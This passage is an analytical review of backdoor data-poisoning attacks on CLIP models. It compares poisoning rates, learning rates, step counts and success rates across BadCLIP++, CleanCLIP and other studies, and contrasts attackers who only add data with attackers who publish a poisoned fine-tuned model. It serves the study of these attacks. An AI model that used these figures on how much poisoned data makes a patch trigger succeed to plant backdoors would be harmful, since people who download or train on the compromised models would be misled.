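The poisoning rate in *BadCLIP++* is thirty times the rate in the word-trigger attack, but the push is only 1.2 times as strong because the fine-tuning run took twice as many steps at a fiftieth of the learning rate. To get the same push with the training settings of *ToxicTextCLIP*, an attacker would need a rate of about 0.012%, or 120 pairs in a million.

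The two fine-tuning runs can't be compared by poisoning rate either. The rate in *BadCLIP++* is six times that in the striped-patch attack by Singh and colleagues, but they used a learning rate ten times higher and a fifth as many steps. The product of poisoning rate, learning rate and steps is therefore only three times as large in *BadCLIP++*. The striped-patch attack succeeded 92% of the time and the *BadCLIP++* attack 97%.

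This measure shows only that the rates aren't comparable. It doesn't account for how learning rates fall during training, and it can't predict success. Singh and colleagues also attacked ViT-L/14, a much larger encoder, with 1% of the data poisoned. Five passes weren't enough to bring both triggers above 95%, so they used eight. Abdelraheem and colleagues reached 99.93% on the same type of encoder with a much weaker push, though with a different trigger and smaller images.

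The measure also doesn't account for whether the model was already trained, which could make the attack easier or harder. A trained model already places captions about bananas near photos of bananas, so it only has to learn to link the patch to bananas. A model trained from scratch has to learn both, and it may lose what it learned early about the patch as everything else changes. But an untrained model also has no established way of treating a patched kitchen photo, so the poison has nothing to override.

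Singh and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on 1 million pairs, with 0.05% poisoned, and the attack succeeded 91.3% of the time. Fine-tuning at the same poisoning rate gave almost the same success rate, 92%, but this is probably a coincidence because the experiments differed in other ways. The model trained from scratch had 500 poisoned pairs instead of 200, and a different trigger that covered the whole image. It also labelled only 5.9% of clean ImageNet photos correctly, compared with about 57% for the fine-tuned models.

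*CleanCLIP* is a closer match. It also used 1,500 patched images in 500,000 pairs and batches of 128, but trained its model from scratch. Its attack succeeded 99.73% of the time, compared with 97% for the fine-tuned model in *BadCLIP++*. The model trained from scratch processed poisoned pairs 96,000 times, while the fine-tuned one did so 15,000 times. Both success rates were near 100%, so their similarity doesn't show that the two models would need the same minimum number of poisoned pairs.

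### When the attacker does the training

Fine-tuning experiments can also represent a different threat. Singh and colleagues assume an attacker who can only add data, as in the original work, and they fine-tune to save computing time. Abdelraheem and colleagues instead assume that the attacker has the model, fine-tunes it on poisoned data and publishes the result for others to download. This attacker chooses all the fine-tuning data, so has no strong reason to keep the number of poisoned pairs small.

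*BadCLIP++* considers both kinds of attacker. Its own attack succeeded 99.99% of the time with 0.3% of the data poisoned, but in its full form the attacker also designs the trigger using a copy of the model and changes the training loss. That rate therefore doesn't show what someone who can only post images and captions could achieve with 1,500 poisoned pairs. The 97% success rate for an ordinary patch is a fairer figure for that person, but it applies only if the victim fine-tunes an already trained model on a dataset this small.
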